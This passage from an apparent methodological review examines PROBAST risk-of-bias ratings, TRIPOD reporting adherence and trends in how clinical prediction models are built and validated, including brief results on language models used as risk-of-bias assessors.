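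Even the warning has an alternative explanation. Three of the six high-risk papers presented models for intensive-care patients in general, who are probably more varied than patients with brain injuries and so easier to rank by risk. Testing such a model only on people with brain injuries could lower its c-statistic even if the original study had no flaws. PROBAST assesses this mismatch under applicability, where the team rated all three papers as high concern.

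The team also recorded how closely the patients and outcomes in each validation matched those in the original study. It judged 164 of the 245 validations to be only distantly related, but did not adjust for this because there were few models and relatedness varied little. It adjusted for study design and found that models developed in ordinary cohorts lost an extra 18 percentage points when tested in trials, whose participants tend to be more alike.

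The low-risk group is also narrow, since 127 of its 139 validations were of a single family of models called IMPACT. Ewout Steyerberg, who helped develop both sets of low-risk models, is an author of the study, though two other researchers did the rating.

Neither study related the ratings to calibration, because too few validation papers reported it in a usable form. Venema and colleagues think calibration may be more sensitive than discrimination to flaws in development. This is plausible, since overfitting makes predictions too extreme even when it barely changes their order. If so, the ratings may be more informative than these results suggest for doctors who act on the predicted risk itself.

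### The ceiling objection

If a tool rates about 95% of models high risk, it can't help anyone choose among them. If someone picked ten models at random from such a literature, all ten would be rated high risk about 60% of the time. Yet models with the same rating can perform very differently. In the cardiovascular registry, a quarter of the validations of high-risk models showed a loss of at least 33%, and another quarter showed a gain of at least 2.6%.

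PROBAST's rules contribute to this ceiling. Many reviewers read them strictly, so a single "no" is enough to rate a study at high risk of bias overall. If a fairly careful study had a 10% chance of a "no" on each of the 20 questions in the 2019 tool, independently of the others, it would have an 88% chance of at least one "no" and therefore of a high-risk rating.

Defenders of PROBAST can reply that most models really are flawed, and the evidence supports them. In the set of 102 models, Venema and colleagues found that failure rates ranged from 39% to 77% across the short form's five analysis questions, which cover basic matters such as sample size, missing data and overfitting. A tool that rated half of these models low risk would seem better at telling models apart, but many of its low ratings would be wrong.

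The reply answers the criticism that PROBAST is too harsh, but it does not help someone choose between two flawed models. Counting the faults might help, because among the high-risk models in the registry, those with fewer faults generally lost less discrimination. Venema and colleagues suggest exploring an intermediate rating. A plain count, however, gives a tiny sample the same weight as a missing performance measure. It seems best for reviewers to publish their answers to every question, so that readers can see which faults a model has and judge whether they matter for the intended use.

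The ceiling also makes progress hard to detect. If a typical study went from five faults to two, it would still be high risk, and overall ratings would show no improvement. Langenhuijsen and colleagues found that risk of bias stayed roughly stable over time, and compared the trend with yearly citations of key methods papers. They suggest that the papers may have had no influence or been too recent to show any, or that low agreement and the ceiling may have hidden a change.

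### Short forms

A full PROBAST assessment can take an hour and requires knowledge of both the disease and the statistics. Venema and colleagues designed their short form so that a trained research assistant could complete it in about 15 minutes. A panel of methodologists chose six questions by judging which faults would do most harm to performance in new patients:

- whether the researchers assessed the outcome properly
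- whether there were enough outcome events for the number of predictors
- whether they kept continuous predictors continuous, rather than cutting them into categories
- how they handled missing data
- whether they chose predictors by testing each one separately against the outcome
- whether they corrected for overfitting

One fault is enough for a high rating on the form. The last two faults don't count when there are at least 25 events per candidate predictor, or at least 50 per predictor in the final model if the number of candidates is unknown, because these faults should then have a negligible effect.

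The short form identified 96 of the 98 models that the full tool had rated high risk, and it raised no false alarms. Neither result is strong evidence for the short form, because rating every model high risk would have identified all 98, and only four low-risk models could have produced false alarms. False alarms were also unlikely because all six questions come from PROBAST, so a fault on the short form should also be a fault on the full tool.

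The short form is most useful as a first step. Assessors apply it to every model, then use the full tool only on those with a low or unclear risk of bias. In the registry, this left 29 of the 556 models for full assessment, and only one of them was at high risk. At 15 minutes for the short form and an hour for the full one, the two steps would take about 170 hours, compared with 556 for full assessments of every model.

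Langenhuijsen and colleagues later developed another short version, SF-PROBAST, and report good agreement with full PROBAST scores. They recommend the same two steps. Either short form can save a review team weeks of work, but neither removes the ceiling effect in the ratings.

### Whether PROBAST+AI changes this

Moons and colleagues based PROBAST+AI partly on earlier research into agreement between assessors, including a large study of how assessors applied the 2019 tool. Assessors using PROBAST+AI rate development and evaluation separately, which should make the results more informative. In the brain injury study, for instance, separate ratings could have helped readers distinguish concern about how a model was built from doubt about its original score of 0.86.

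PROBAST+AI still has the rules that create the ceiling. Among reviews that used it, *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes* (2026) let one domain decide the overall rating, and *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Treatment Response in Patients With Anxiety Disorders* (2026) let one answer count against a whole domain. In Shahzad and colleagues' fertility review, which also used PROBAST+AI, 83% of ratings were high, compared with 95% in the cardiovascular registry. The two reviews covered different fields and periods, so the tool may not be the reason for the difference.

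There appears to be no published test of how well independent assessors agree when they use PROBAST+AI. Agreement could be higher or lower than with the original PROBAST, since the new questions are better suited to machine learning but a full assessment now involves 34 of them instead of 20. Some evidence may come from reviews that record their own agreement. *Assessing performance, calibration, and explainability of machine learning versus traditional models* (2026) describes a planned review of models for patients with bleeding in the brain, in which the team plans to practise on a subset of studies and then calculate Cohen's kappa for two reviewers. If nearly every study is rated high risk, that kappa could be low even when the reviewers seldom disagree.

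### Language models as assessors

Large language models could make PROBAST assessments much faster, but published tests have mostly used other tools. In Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, ChatGPT-o3 assessed 50 randomized trials with RoB 2, the standard tool for such trials. Its agreement with the team's own panel had a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.14 for its agreement with the reviewers who originally rated the trials. It flagged 46% of the trials that people had rated high risk and 31% of the others.

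Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and GPT models with ROBINS-I, a tool for studies that compare treatments without randomization. Claude gave consistent ratings, but they often differed from those of human reviewers. Gemini was consistent and moderately to highly accurate, while GPT matched the human overall rating only 23% of the time. The team concluded that off-the-shelf models could not yet do these assessments reliably. Newer models may do better, but human ratings are an uncertain standard to measure them against, because a model can't agree closely with two reviewers who disagree with each other.

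*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) used disagreements between language models and human experts to find ambiguous items in GRoLTS, a checklist for studies that sort people by how they change over time. After the team reworded those items, the two agreed more. The same method could show which PROBAST questions need clearer wording, whether or not a language model does the rating.

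Any test on PROBAST itself would have to look beyond the overall rating. A program that always answered "high risk" would have matched the final ratings for 98 of Venema's 102 models, giving a raw agreement of 96% but a kappa of zero.

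## How completely published studies report

Most papers on prediction models leave out much of what TRIPOD requires, and an assessor can't judge what isn't reported. Average adherence, the share of applicable TRIPOD items that a study reports, ranges from 28% to 76% across reviews, partly because the reviewers counted differently.

### How researchers score adherence

The 2015 checklist has no scoring rule. Heus, Damen and colleagues (2019) therefore turned its 22 items into a form that splits each item into the separate facts it asks for, called elements. A title has four: the type of study, the fact that it concerns a prediction model, the patients and the outcome. An abstract has twelve. An item earns a point only if the paper reports every element that applies, and the score is a simple proportion:

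> adherence = (items reported in full) / (items that apply to the study)

This all-or-nothing rule makes long items less likely to count as complete. If each element were reported 90% of the time, independently of the others, 66% of titles would be complete with four elements (0.9⁴), but only 28% of abstracts with twelve (0.9¹²). The rule makes sense for some items, such as the presentation of the model, because nobody can calculate a risk without the intercept. It makes less sense for abstracts, which are still useful with eleven of the twelve elements.

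*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* updates the form for the current checklist. The new form has 37 main items and 136 elements, and it scores some of them automatically. It has separate versions for papers that develop a model, evaluate one, or do both.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

According to *Assessing adherence of prediction model reports to the TRIPOD guideline*, the guidance for the 2015 checklist's form, investigators need uniform methods to compare adherence over time or between fields, and should report any changes they make. Many reviewers have used other methods. Zeng and Liu note in *Artificial intelligence tools for automating assessments of reporting guideline adherence* that reporting guidelines in general lack scoring criteria, so researchers devise their own, and most assess only some of the items.

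The treatment of incomplete items makes the largest difference. Take a paper to which 30 items apply, and suppose it reports 12 in full, 12 in part and six not at all:

| Scoring rule | Adherence |
|---|---|
| A point only for a complete item | 40% |
| Half a point for an incomplete item | 60% |
| A point for any relevant information | 80% |

The half-point rule is in real use, for example in *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults*.

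Reviewers also differ in how they score items that apply only if a study took a certain step, such as updating the model. Suppose a paper reports 30 of 40 items, and five of the other ten don't apply to it. It scores 75% if the reviewer counts those five as missing and 86% if the reviewer leaves them out.

Papers that both develop a model and test it on outside patients also tend to score higher than papers that only develop one. Median scores were 68% and 45% in *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor*, and 49% and 38% in *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a review of cancer models. A review with many papers that do both will therefore show higher scores, even if authors in its field are no more thorough.

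*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review of research on joint replacement, does not combine two studies of reporting adherence because they used different instruments, periods and samples. Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the same people applied the same rule to every paper.

### Reporting before TRIPOD

An earlier review by the team that developed the 2019 form measured how completely studies reported their models before TRIPOD. It searched the ten highest-impact journals in each of 37 medical fields and found 146 papers, which described 170 models. The median paper reported 44% of the applicable items. The middle half of papers reported between 35% and 52%, and the most complete reported 81%.

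Authors nearly always described their data source (95%) and gave an overall interpretation of their results (97%). They were much worse at providing what another team would need:

- 17% of the models came with everything needed to calculate a patient's risk.
- 14% came with complete performance results. Most papers gave a measure of discrimination (79%), but few gave one of calibration (29%).
- 39% came with an adequate account of how the researchers had handled missing data.
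- 5% had a complete title and 2% a complete abstract.

The team found no link between completeness of reporting and either sample size or the journal's impact factor. The journals all ranked high in their fields, so reporting elsewhere may have been worse.

### Seven leading journals before and after 2015

Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, examined whether reporting changed after the checklist appeared. They compared 32 papers from 2012 to 2014 with 38 from 2016 and 2017, all from the seven general medical journals with the highest impact factors, and left out 2015 as a transition year. Two reviewers scored each paper on the all-or-nothing form, giving credit for anything reported in a supplement.

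Average adherence to TRIPOD was 74% before its publication and 76% after. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 7 percentage points, so a small gain is possible but a large one is unlikely. After publication, authors reported 16 items more often and 17 less often.

Among papers from the later period, the team found no difference in completeness between those that cited TRIPOD and those that did not. Completeness also did not differ by whether a paper's journal had published the TRIPOD statement or required authors to follow it. The comparison by journal requirement is weak because the team used the journals' rules at the time of its own study and did not know which journals had enforced a checklist in 2016 and 2017. The five papers that included a filled-in checklist still reported only 80% of the items on average.

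The research methods changed more than the overall score:

| | 2012–2014 | 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting** | | |
| Average adherence | 74% | 76% |
| Full model, including intercept or baseline risk | 27% | 42% |
| Information on missing data | 59% | 71% |
| Proper description of participants | 50% | 37% |
| Complete abstract | 16% | 8% |
| **Methods** | | |
| Measured calibration | 66% | 87% |
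| Developed a model and validated it externally | 31% | 39% |
| Used multiple imputation for missing data | 38% | 50% |
| Chose predictors by testing each one separately | 67% | 44% |

Statisticians advise against only the last of these methods, so all four changes are improvements. The use of calibration plots rose from 50% to 82%, and the number of papers that measured clinical usefulness, for example by net benefit, rose from two to seven.

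With so few papers, some of these changes could be due to chance. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 41 percentage points for the rise in calibration, and −11 to 36 for the rise in multiple imputation. The mix of papers also changed, with prognostic models making up 59% of the earlier group and 89% of the later one.

Losses on other items offset the gains from better methods, so the overall score did not rise. Some of those losses matter little. For example, fewer studies reported the separate association between each predictor and the outcome (86% before, 64% after), but TRIPOD+AI has since dropped that item. The poorer descriptions of participants matter more, because they make applicability harder to judge.

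Even before TRIPOD, papers in the seven journals scored 30 points higher than those in the 37-field sample. Stricter editing may explain much of this difference, and more than half of the 70 papers came from one journal, *The BMJ*. But different reviewers applied the form in the two studies and may have interpreted it differently.

### Recent studies and the newer checklist

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* reviews 53 studies that each developed a model and validated it both internally and externally. Most of the models predicted death or severe illness in hospital, and two thirds used age as a predictor. Average adherence to TRIPOD was only 34%, and no study adequately justified its sample size.

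The reviewers scored the 31 regression studies on the 2015 checklist and the 22 machine learning studies on TRIPOD+AI. The regression studies averaged 38% and the machine learning studies 28%, a difference of about ten points (95% confidence interval 4 to 15). The title suggests that machine learning studies report less completely, but the comparison can't establish that, because the reviewers used a different checklist for each group. All 53 studies had also appeared by 2023, before TRIPOD+AI existed.

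The share of studies that meet an item depends heavily on which checklist is used. Of the regression studies, 74% met the single 2015 item on supplementary resources. TRIPOD+AI has separate items for these resources, and of the machine learning studies, 0% met the item on the protocol, 14% the one on registration, 32% the one on data and 32% the one on code. For the overall interpretation of results, 97% of the regression studies met the 2015 item and 0% of the machine learning studies met the TRIPOD+AI item. Researchers who use machine learning do interpret their results, but TRIPOD+AI added fairness to this item, and under the all-or-nothing rule a paper that doesn't discuss fairness gets no credit for its interpretation.

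The gap seems smaller, if there is one, when machine learning and regression papers are scored on the same checklist. The review of machine learning models in cancer applied the 2015 checklist to 62 papers from 2019 and found a median adherence of 41%. That is close to the 44% for regression papers before TRIPOD, although the two studies covered different fields and years.

The COVID-19 reviewers suggest that the low scores they found may partly reflect their strict entry criteria, which excluded studies without external validation. This seems unlikely, since papers with external validation usually score higher than those without. They also suggest that the rush to publish during the pandemic contributed, which is more plausible. One reviewer scored most of the studies, after reaching more than 90% agreement with a colleague on a tenth of them.

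Two reviews in other fields used versions of TRIPOD+AI and found much higher adherence. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assessed 30 studies of oesophageal cancer and found median adherence of 65%. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (Salama, Godinich and colleagues, 2025) assessed 28 studies of people with or at risk of cancer and found average adherence of 60%.

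| Share of studies that met the item | COVID-19, machine learning | Oesophageal cancer | Sexual health in cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 14% | 87% | 100% |
| Abstract | 0% | Scored in six parts, 0% to 97% | 100% |
| The model itself | 5% | 33% | 100% |
| Average or median, all items | 28% | 65% | 60% |

Reviewers found that titles and abstracts were almost always complete in one field and almost never in another, probably because they set different standards. Yan and colleagues modified the checklist into 56 questions and gave a point for each "yes". They split the abstract into six parts, so a paper could earn credit for its results and conclusions even without a registration number, which every paper omitted. Salama and colleagues credited all 28 studies with specifying the model, although none shared its code and some were not prediction model studies in the usual sense.

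*Risk prediction models for cardiac rupture after acute myocardial infarction* (2026) reports 74% adherence to the 2015 checklist, again with every title and abstract complete. A reader who took these figures at face value might conclude that research on cardiac rupture is as well reported as papers in leading medical journals.

However, strict scoring doesn't always produce a low figure. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* (Hameed, Dwyer-Hemmings and colleagues, 2025) applied the all-or-nothing rule to 140 regression papers from three radiology journals and found median adherence of 57%, even though only 2% of titles and 3% of abstracts were complete. Some of the variation between reviews therefore probably reflects real differences between fields, but nobody can say how much until reviewers score every field the same way.

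Only Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, compares papers from before and after the new checklist. He took abstracts on AI prediction models in orthopaedics, 214 from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI appeared and 308 from the 18 months after, and scored four items from its checklist for abstracts:

| Item in the abstract | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which performance measures the researchers used | 97% | 98% |
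| Numbers of participants and outcome events | 33% | 40% |
| Performance with confidence intervals | 19% | 17% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and no abstract in either period met all four items. Reporting of the numbers of participants and events may still have improved a little, because the observed rise of seven points in samples of this size is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a gain of about 15 points.

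Singh did all the scoring alone, and abstracts can't show whether the full papers improved. Many of the later papers must have been written, and some submitted, before their authors could have seen the checklist. The study shows only that TRIPOD+AI had no large early effect on abstracts in one specialty.

### How often papers report the items that reveal shift

Adherence is especially uneven on the items that help readers see whether a model's new patients differ from its old ones. These are the figures from the two reviews that give them item by item:

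| Item | COVID-19, regression | COVID-19, machine learning | Oesophageal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of data collection | 32% | 14% | 87% |
| Differences between development and evaluation data | 3% | 9% | 63% |
| Comparison of patients with those in the development data | 55% | Not scored | 90% |
| How the analysis handled variation between hospitals | Not scored | Not scored | 36% |
| Results on variation between hospitals | Not scored | Not scored | 43% |
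| Model updating | Not scored | Not scored | 0% |

The missing data collection dates are a serious gap in the COVID-19 studies because treatments, vaccination and the virus changed within months. Without the dates, readers can't tell which phase of the pandemic a model's data came from.

The COVID-19 reviewers marked the items on variation between hospitals as not applicable, although 87% of the models used data from several centres. The conditional wording of these items allows this. Yan and colleagues did score these items and found that most studies did not meet them. In the sexual health review, 18% of studies dealt with heterogeneity and 14% with updating.

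The oesophageal cancer studies probably scored 0% for updating because they had not updated any models and so had nothing to report. All the COVID-19 studies had separate data for external validation and could have described how these differed from the development data, but only 3% did.

Before TRIPOD, just 5% of papers that only tested an existing model compared their patients with those in the development study. Papers that test existing models can still be scarce. All 140 radiology papers presented a new model, and none tested or updated someone else's published model. Reporting new models more completely would not produce more studies that test existing ones.

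### Journal policy

Heus, Idema and colleagues (2024), in *Increased endorsement of TRIPOD and other reporting guidelines*, read high-impact medical journals' instructions to authors. In 2017, 27 of 337 journals (8%) mentioned TRIPOD. By 2022, 67 (20%) did, and 73% mentioned at least one reporting guideline. Only a quarter of the journals that mentioned TRIPOD, or about 5% of all those surveyed, required authors to follow it.

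Advising authors to consult TRIPOD achieves little by itself. *European Radiology* does this, and four of its 96 papers in the radiology review cited TRIPOD. The rate was almost the same in *Radiology*, which did not mention TRIPOD, where two of 42 papers cited it. Hameed and colleagues want radiology journals to make the checklist compulsory, as the *British Journal of Radiology* does.

Experience with other guidelines gives this proposal some support. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues report that journals endorsing CONSORT, the guideline for randomized trials, published more complete reports than other journals. The same was true of STARD, for studies of diagnostic tests, but not of REMARK, for studies of tumour markers. Singh cites evidence that compulsory checklists work better than endorsement alone.

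Even when authors must submit a completed checklist, somebody still needs to check it. The one radiology paper that included a completed checklist scored 52%, below the median for papers in general. Its authors had presumably ticked items they had only partly covered or had not understood. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues consider training in using the checklist even more important than making authors submit it, because the detailed explanatory paper may put off inexperienced researchers.

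### Missing protocols

None of the COVID-19 machine learning studies or the oesophageal cancer studies met the item on protocols, although stating that there was no protocol would have been enough. Of the COVID-19 studies, 14% met the item on registration, as did 10% of the oesophageal cancer studies. Researchers can add a missing intercept at a journal's request just before publication, but they have to write a protocol before the analysis starts.

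Without a protocol, an adherence score can be misleading. Suppose a team develops models to predict death at 30 days, 90 days and one year, but publishes only the 90-day model because it had the best c-statistic. The paper could describe that model in full and score well. A reader with the protocol would see that two planned analyses were missing and suspect that the published c-statistic was too high.

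### Automated checking

Scoring a paper by hand takes so long that reviewers usually cover only a few dozen papers or a few items. Software could score thousands of papers and also warn authors about gaps before publication. Zeng and Liu describe older programs that complete the CONSORT checklist from the text of a trial report. Each needs many hand-labelled examples and works only for the guideline it was built for. Most also search for single passages, although the required facts may be spread across text, tables and figures.

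Large language models can work with any checklist, but their scoring can still be inconsistent. A model may give a different answer when asked whether a paper reports an item than when asked whether it reports the item fully, which is also how lenient and strict reviewers differ. Answers can also vary between runs with identical settings. When Zeng and Liu published their plan for a systematic review of these tools in April 2026, nobody had brought together the evidence on how well they perform. The 136 elements of the new adherence form may help, because "Does the paper give the number of outcome events?" is much easier to answer consistently than "Is the abstract complete?"

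### Whether TRIPOD made a difference

The most direct test of the 2015 checklist, a before-and-after study of leading journals, found no clear effect on completeness. It covered only the checklist's first two years, which may be too short, although reporting of diagnostic studies did improve within two years of STARD. The journals also had high standards to begin with, so the checklist had less to improve there than elsewhere.

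Reviews over longer periods show slow gains that are hard to attribute to TRIPOD. In obstetrics, median adherence was 44% from 2011 to 2015 and 47% from 2016 to 2020. *Machine learning in vascular surgery* found adherence of 37% for papers from 1991 to 2000, 40% for the next decade and 43% for 2011 to 2021. That rise began long before the checklist was written and did not noticeably speed up afterwards. A simple comparison of papers before and after 2015 would count this existing trend as an effect of TRIPOD.

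Comparing authors who cite TRIPOD with those who don't avoids that problem but has its own biases. In *Reporting Quality of Studies Developing and Validating Melanoma Prediction Models*, only three studies claimed to follow TRIPOD, and their adherence was 75%, against 56% for the rest. The six radiology papers that cited TRIPOD had a median adherence of 64%, compared with 57% for all 140. Careful authors are probably more likely both to cite a guideline and to report their work thoroughly, so a gap would appear even if the checklist had no effect. Authors may also learn from TRIPOD, or from a reviewer who knows it, without citing it, which would hide a real effect.

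The cause of the improvement in methods is also hard to identify. Several series of articles on how to build and test prediction models appeared in the same years, and Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues name them as a possible cause. TRIPOD's explanatory paper also discusses good methods, so it may have contributed.

A journal could test whether enforcing the TRIPOD checklist improves reporting by randomly assigning some submissions to an editor who checks them item by item, and having assessors who don't know the assignment score the published papers. The result would help journals decide whether to enforce it, but couldn't show how completely studies would report if TRIPOD had never existed.

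## Whether models are now built and validated better

TRIPOD's effect on reporting is hard to detect, but researchers may have become better at building and testing models. Four changes would count as progress: larger samples, routine calibration checks, more tests on patients outside the development data, and fewer new models for purposes that existing ones already serve.

Nearly all the evidence comes from reading papers, so it mixes what researchers did with what they reported. If 40% of teams check calibration and 70% of those report it, a reviewer will find it in 28% of papers. If the share of those teams reporting it later rises to 90%, the reviewer will find it in 36% of papers, even though the same proportion of teams check calibration.

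### Counting the models

The estimate of nearly 250,000 papers that develop a model comes from *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (2025). The team searched two databases for the years 1995 to 2020 and got 5.7 million records. It screened a random sample of 410 records from each year, 10,660 in all, and found 222 papers that developed a model. Of these, 109 used regression and 113 used other methods, such as machine learning. To scale up from the sample, the team used this formula:

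> number of papers = (share of sampled records that develop a model) × (records found) / (sensitivity of the search)

Sensitivity is the share of relevant papers that a search catches, and an earlier test of this search found it to be 98%. Applying the formula to the whole sample at once gives about 60,000 regression papers. The team instead weighted each year by its number of records. Later years have more records, and a larger share of those records describe model development, so the estimate rose to 82,772 (95% confidence interval 65,313 to 100,231). Adding papers that used other methods brought the total to 147,714.

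The best-known figure, 248,431 papers, covers 1950 to 2024. About 100,000 of those papers fall outside the years the team sampled, so the team estimated their number from a growth curve fitted to the sampled years. The search covered only papers in English and used terms that predate the boom in machine learning, so the true number may be higher.

The 109 regression papers show how researchers typically worked:

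- 28% gave some information on calibration, and 14% showed a calibration plot.
- 25% validated the model internally and 13% externally.
- 34% presented the final model.

These percentages are imprecise because they come from so few papers. The 95% confidence interval for external validation, for example, runs from about 8% to 20%. The percentages also cover 26 years of research rather than current practice, and older papers are overrepresented because the team drew the same number of records from every year.

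Most of the studies were small. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, report a median of 305 patients for the same 109 papers. The median number of outcome events was 76, below the usual minimum of 100 for testing a model, let alone building one. The number of events was not given in 43% of the papers.

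### What happens to a model after publication

Arshi and Cowley's team also screened 5,821 later publications that cited the 109 papers to see what became of these models. Only 18 papers (17%) had a model that was later validated externally, and for ten of those papers, independent researchers did at least one validation. The estimated chance of an external validation within ten years was 16%. One model accounted for 25 of the 66 validation papers. Only one paper had a model whose effect on care had been studied.

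Citation searches miss some papers, so the true validation rate could be higher. But *Reporting performance of prognostic models in cancer*, a review that predates TRIPOD, found similar rates. In that review, 11% of studies tested their model on outside patients, and 21% of the models were externally validated within four years. For the 109 papers, the figures are 13% and, over a longer period, 23%.

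Hospitals use some models despite a lack of validation. For each of the 109 papers, the team asked the authors whether doctors had used their model. Of the 34 who replied, 17 said yes, reporting use at a median of five sites. Only four of these 17 models had an external validation after publication, and none had a published study of its effect on care. Depending on how many of the non-respondents' models were in use, the true share could be between 16% and 84%. The lower end seems more likely, because authors whose models are in use have more reason to answer.

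Researchers also keep developing new models where others already exist. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, a 2026 review, found 77 models from three decades of research. External validations were concentrated on a few, and there were no impact studies. In fertility treatment, the standard reference is a set of regression models built from the records of 113,873 British women. Shahzad and colleagues found that only one of the 48 machine learning studies in their review refitted a reference model to its own data for comparison.

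The new models may add little. In the 16 fertility studies that allowed a pooled comparison, the best machine learning model had an AUROC about 0.06 higher than logistic regression fitted to the same data. Most of the larger gains came from studies with weak designs, and the gain was 0.01 in the only comparison on patients from a later period. A field with fewer redundant models would have more studies like that one, which test whether a new model outperforms an old one on new patients.

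### Trends since 2005

Two large reviews compare papers from different periods. Lusa, Kappenberg and colleagues, in *Changes in prediction modelling in biomedicine*, combined data from eight earlier reviews, which covered 1,448 prognostic models in 887 papers. They left one review, on COVID-19, out of the trends because it would have dominated the most recent period. The remaining 519 papers show this pattern:

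| Share of papers | 2005–2009 | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | 46% | 55% | 71% | 66% |
| Discrimination reported | 43% | 66% | 74% | 70% |
| Calibration reported | 26% | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| External validation in the same paper | 17% | 19% | 16% | 13% |

Internal validation became more common, and researchers relied less on a single random split of their data. The average number of patients and outcome events grew between 2015 and 2019, then levelled off. Researchers also imputed missing values more often, though half of the papers still did not explain how they handled missing data. Calibration and external validation did not improve. Lusa and colleagues conclude that practice has changed less than one might have expected.

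The changing mix of papers could hide some progress. The share that used only machine learning rose from 24% in 2010–2014 to 39% in 2020–2021, mainly because of one review on vascular surgery. Across all 887 papers, calibration appeared in 39% of those that used only regression or similar methods and in 9% of those that used only machine learning. More machine learning papers would therefore lower the overall percentage even if researchers in every field checked calibration a little more often.

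The second review avoids part of this problem by covering a single kind of data. Yang, Kors and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development*, examined 579 prognostic models built from electronic health records:

| | 2009–2014 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 135 | 444 |
| Median number of outcome events | 536 | 857 |
| Median number of candidate predictors | 21 | 46 |
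| No test beyond apparent performance | 13% | 7% |
| External validation in the same paper | 10% | 12% |
| Calibration plot, among internal validations | 29% | 28% |
| Regression model presented in full | 53% | 49% |

The number of models more than tripled, but the methods hardly changed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in external validation runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 8, so a large improvement is unlikely. Studies had more outcome events, which should reduce overfitting, but the number of candidate predictors more than doubled, which may have cancelled that benefit.

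Both reviews include only validations reported in the paper that presented the model, so they miss later tests by other teams. Arshi and colleagues counted later tests and found that models published before and after 2010 had a similar chance of being validated.

### The risk-of-bias record

Overall PROBAST ratings are too uniformly high to show progress, but reviews that give more detail show which failings recur.

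The broadest of them covers machine learning in all fields of medicine. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models developed using supervised machine learning techniques*, drew a random sample of papers from 2018 and 2019 and found 152 that developed a model. They assessed one model per paper, along with 19 external validations, and rated 87% of these 171 analyses at high risk of bias. Three reviews of narrower groups of papers came to similar results:

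| Review | What it rated | High risk of bias | Calibration reported | Tested on outside or later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, all fields | 171 analyses | 87% | Not given | 13% |
| Models in clinical use | 37 publications | 86% | 32% | 27% |
| Fertility treatment | 48 studies | 83% | 58% | 25% |
| Neurosurgery | 1,063 studies | 90% | 36% | 32% |

The second row comes from *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, for which Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) looked for prognostic models that hospitals or doctors had put into use. They found 56 models in 37 publications, and the last two percentages in the row refer to the models. The few models that reach patients are rated no better than the rest of the literature.

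The neurosurgery figures come from *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026), which used PROBAST with extra considerations for machine learning and rated none of the 1,063 studies at low risk. The ratings in the fertility review are uncertain. When two of its authors independently reassessed every study, one agreed with the first author's overall rating in only 59% of cases and the other in 68%. After settling the differences, the team changed 11 overall ratings, 10 of them towards higher risk.

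Most of the problems are in the analysis. In the 152 machine learning papers, Andaur Navarro and colleagues found too few events for the number of predictors in 56%, poor handling of missing data in 41% and inadequate protection against overfitting in 39%. Many other papers gave too little information for a judgement. Only 13% clearly handled missing data well, and 10% clearly used suitable performance measures. Small samples persist in newer work, and some of the fertility studies compared several machine learning methods on development data from only 90 to 140 patients.

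Such models accumulated quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* is a living review, updated as new papers appeared, and by 7 April 2020 it already included 66 models from 51 studies. Lusa and colleagues later examined 501 newly developed prognostic models from the same review, published in 368 papers. These papers had a median of 365 patients, compared with 660 in papers on other diseases from the same period. The COVID-19 papers reported calibration less often (22% against 28%), but external validation twice as often (26% against 13%).

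The risk-of-bias ratings were so uniformly poor that they were little help in choosing a model to test. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* used the living review to find models to test on new patients. In the July 2020 update, every model for predicting death from COVID-19 was at high risk of bias in at least one domain, so requiring a low overall rating would have left no models from that update to test. The study therefore excluded models only for a high risk of bias in the participants domain, poor applicability or reliance on medical images. Testing many published models side by side is still one of the improvements the field needs, and a living review makes it easier by keeping a list of candidates.

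### Whether researchers now look for shift

The simplest way to look for dataset shift is to test a model at another hospital or on later patients. The two trend reviews show no clear increase in such tests. In the later period reviewed by Yang and colleagues, only five of the 55 externally validated models were tested on data from another country.

Reviews of single fields sometimes give higher figures. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* found that 23% of papers from 2019 included an external validation, about twice the share in the older cancer review. The comparison is weak because the older review was not limited to machine learning. Reviews also define external validation differently. Yang and colleagues counted a validation as external only if it used a different database, whereas the 25% for fertility treatment includes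 validations on later patients at the same clinic.

Papers that include an external validation may still not report how much performance changed. Shahzad and colleagues found only seven fertility studies that reported both internal and external results for the same kind of prediction. On average, the AUROC was 0.04 lower in external validation, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.03. Seven studies are too few to show how well these models perform in new patients.

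Variation between hospitals gets even less attention. Of the 109 papers Arshi and colleagues reviewed, 58% used data from a single centre, which made it impossible to measure that variation. Researchers also rarely return to existing models. Of the 1,063 neurosurgery studies, only two were solely tests of a previously published model.

Saelmans and colleagues found reports of updating for only seven of the 56 models in use that they reviewed, although updating should be most common among such models because hospitals can see their errors. Four of the seven had been recalibrated, and only one report said how long after development the model was updated (two years). The true share could be higher, because hospitals may update models without reporting it and the single reviewer who extracted the data may have missed some reports. On this evidence, though, most doctors who use a published model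 can't find out whether anyone has checked it for drift.

### Why change is slow
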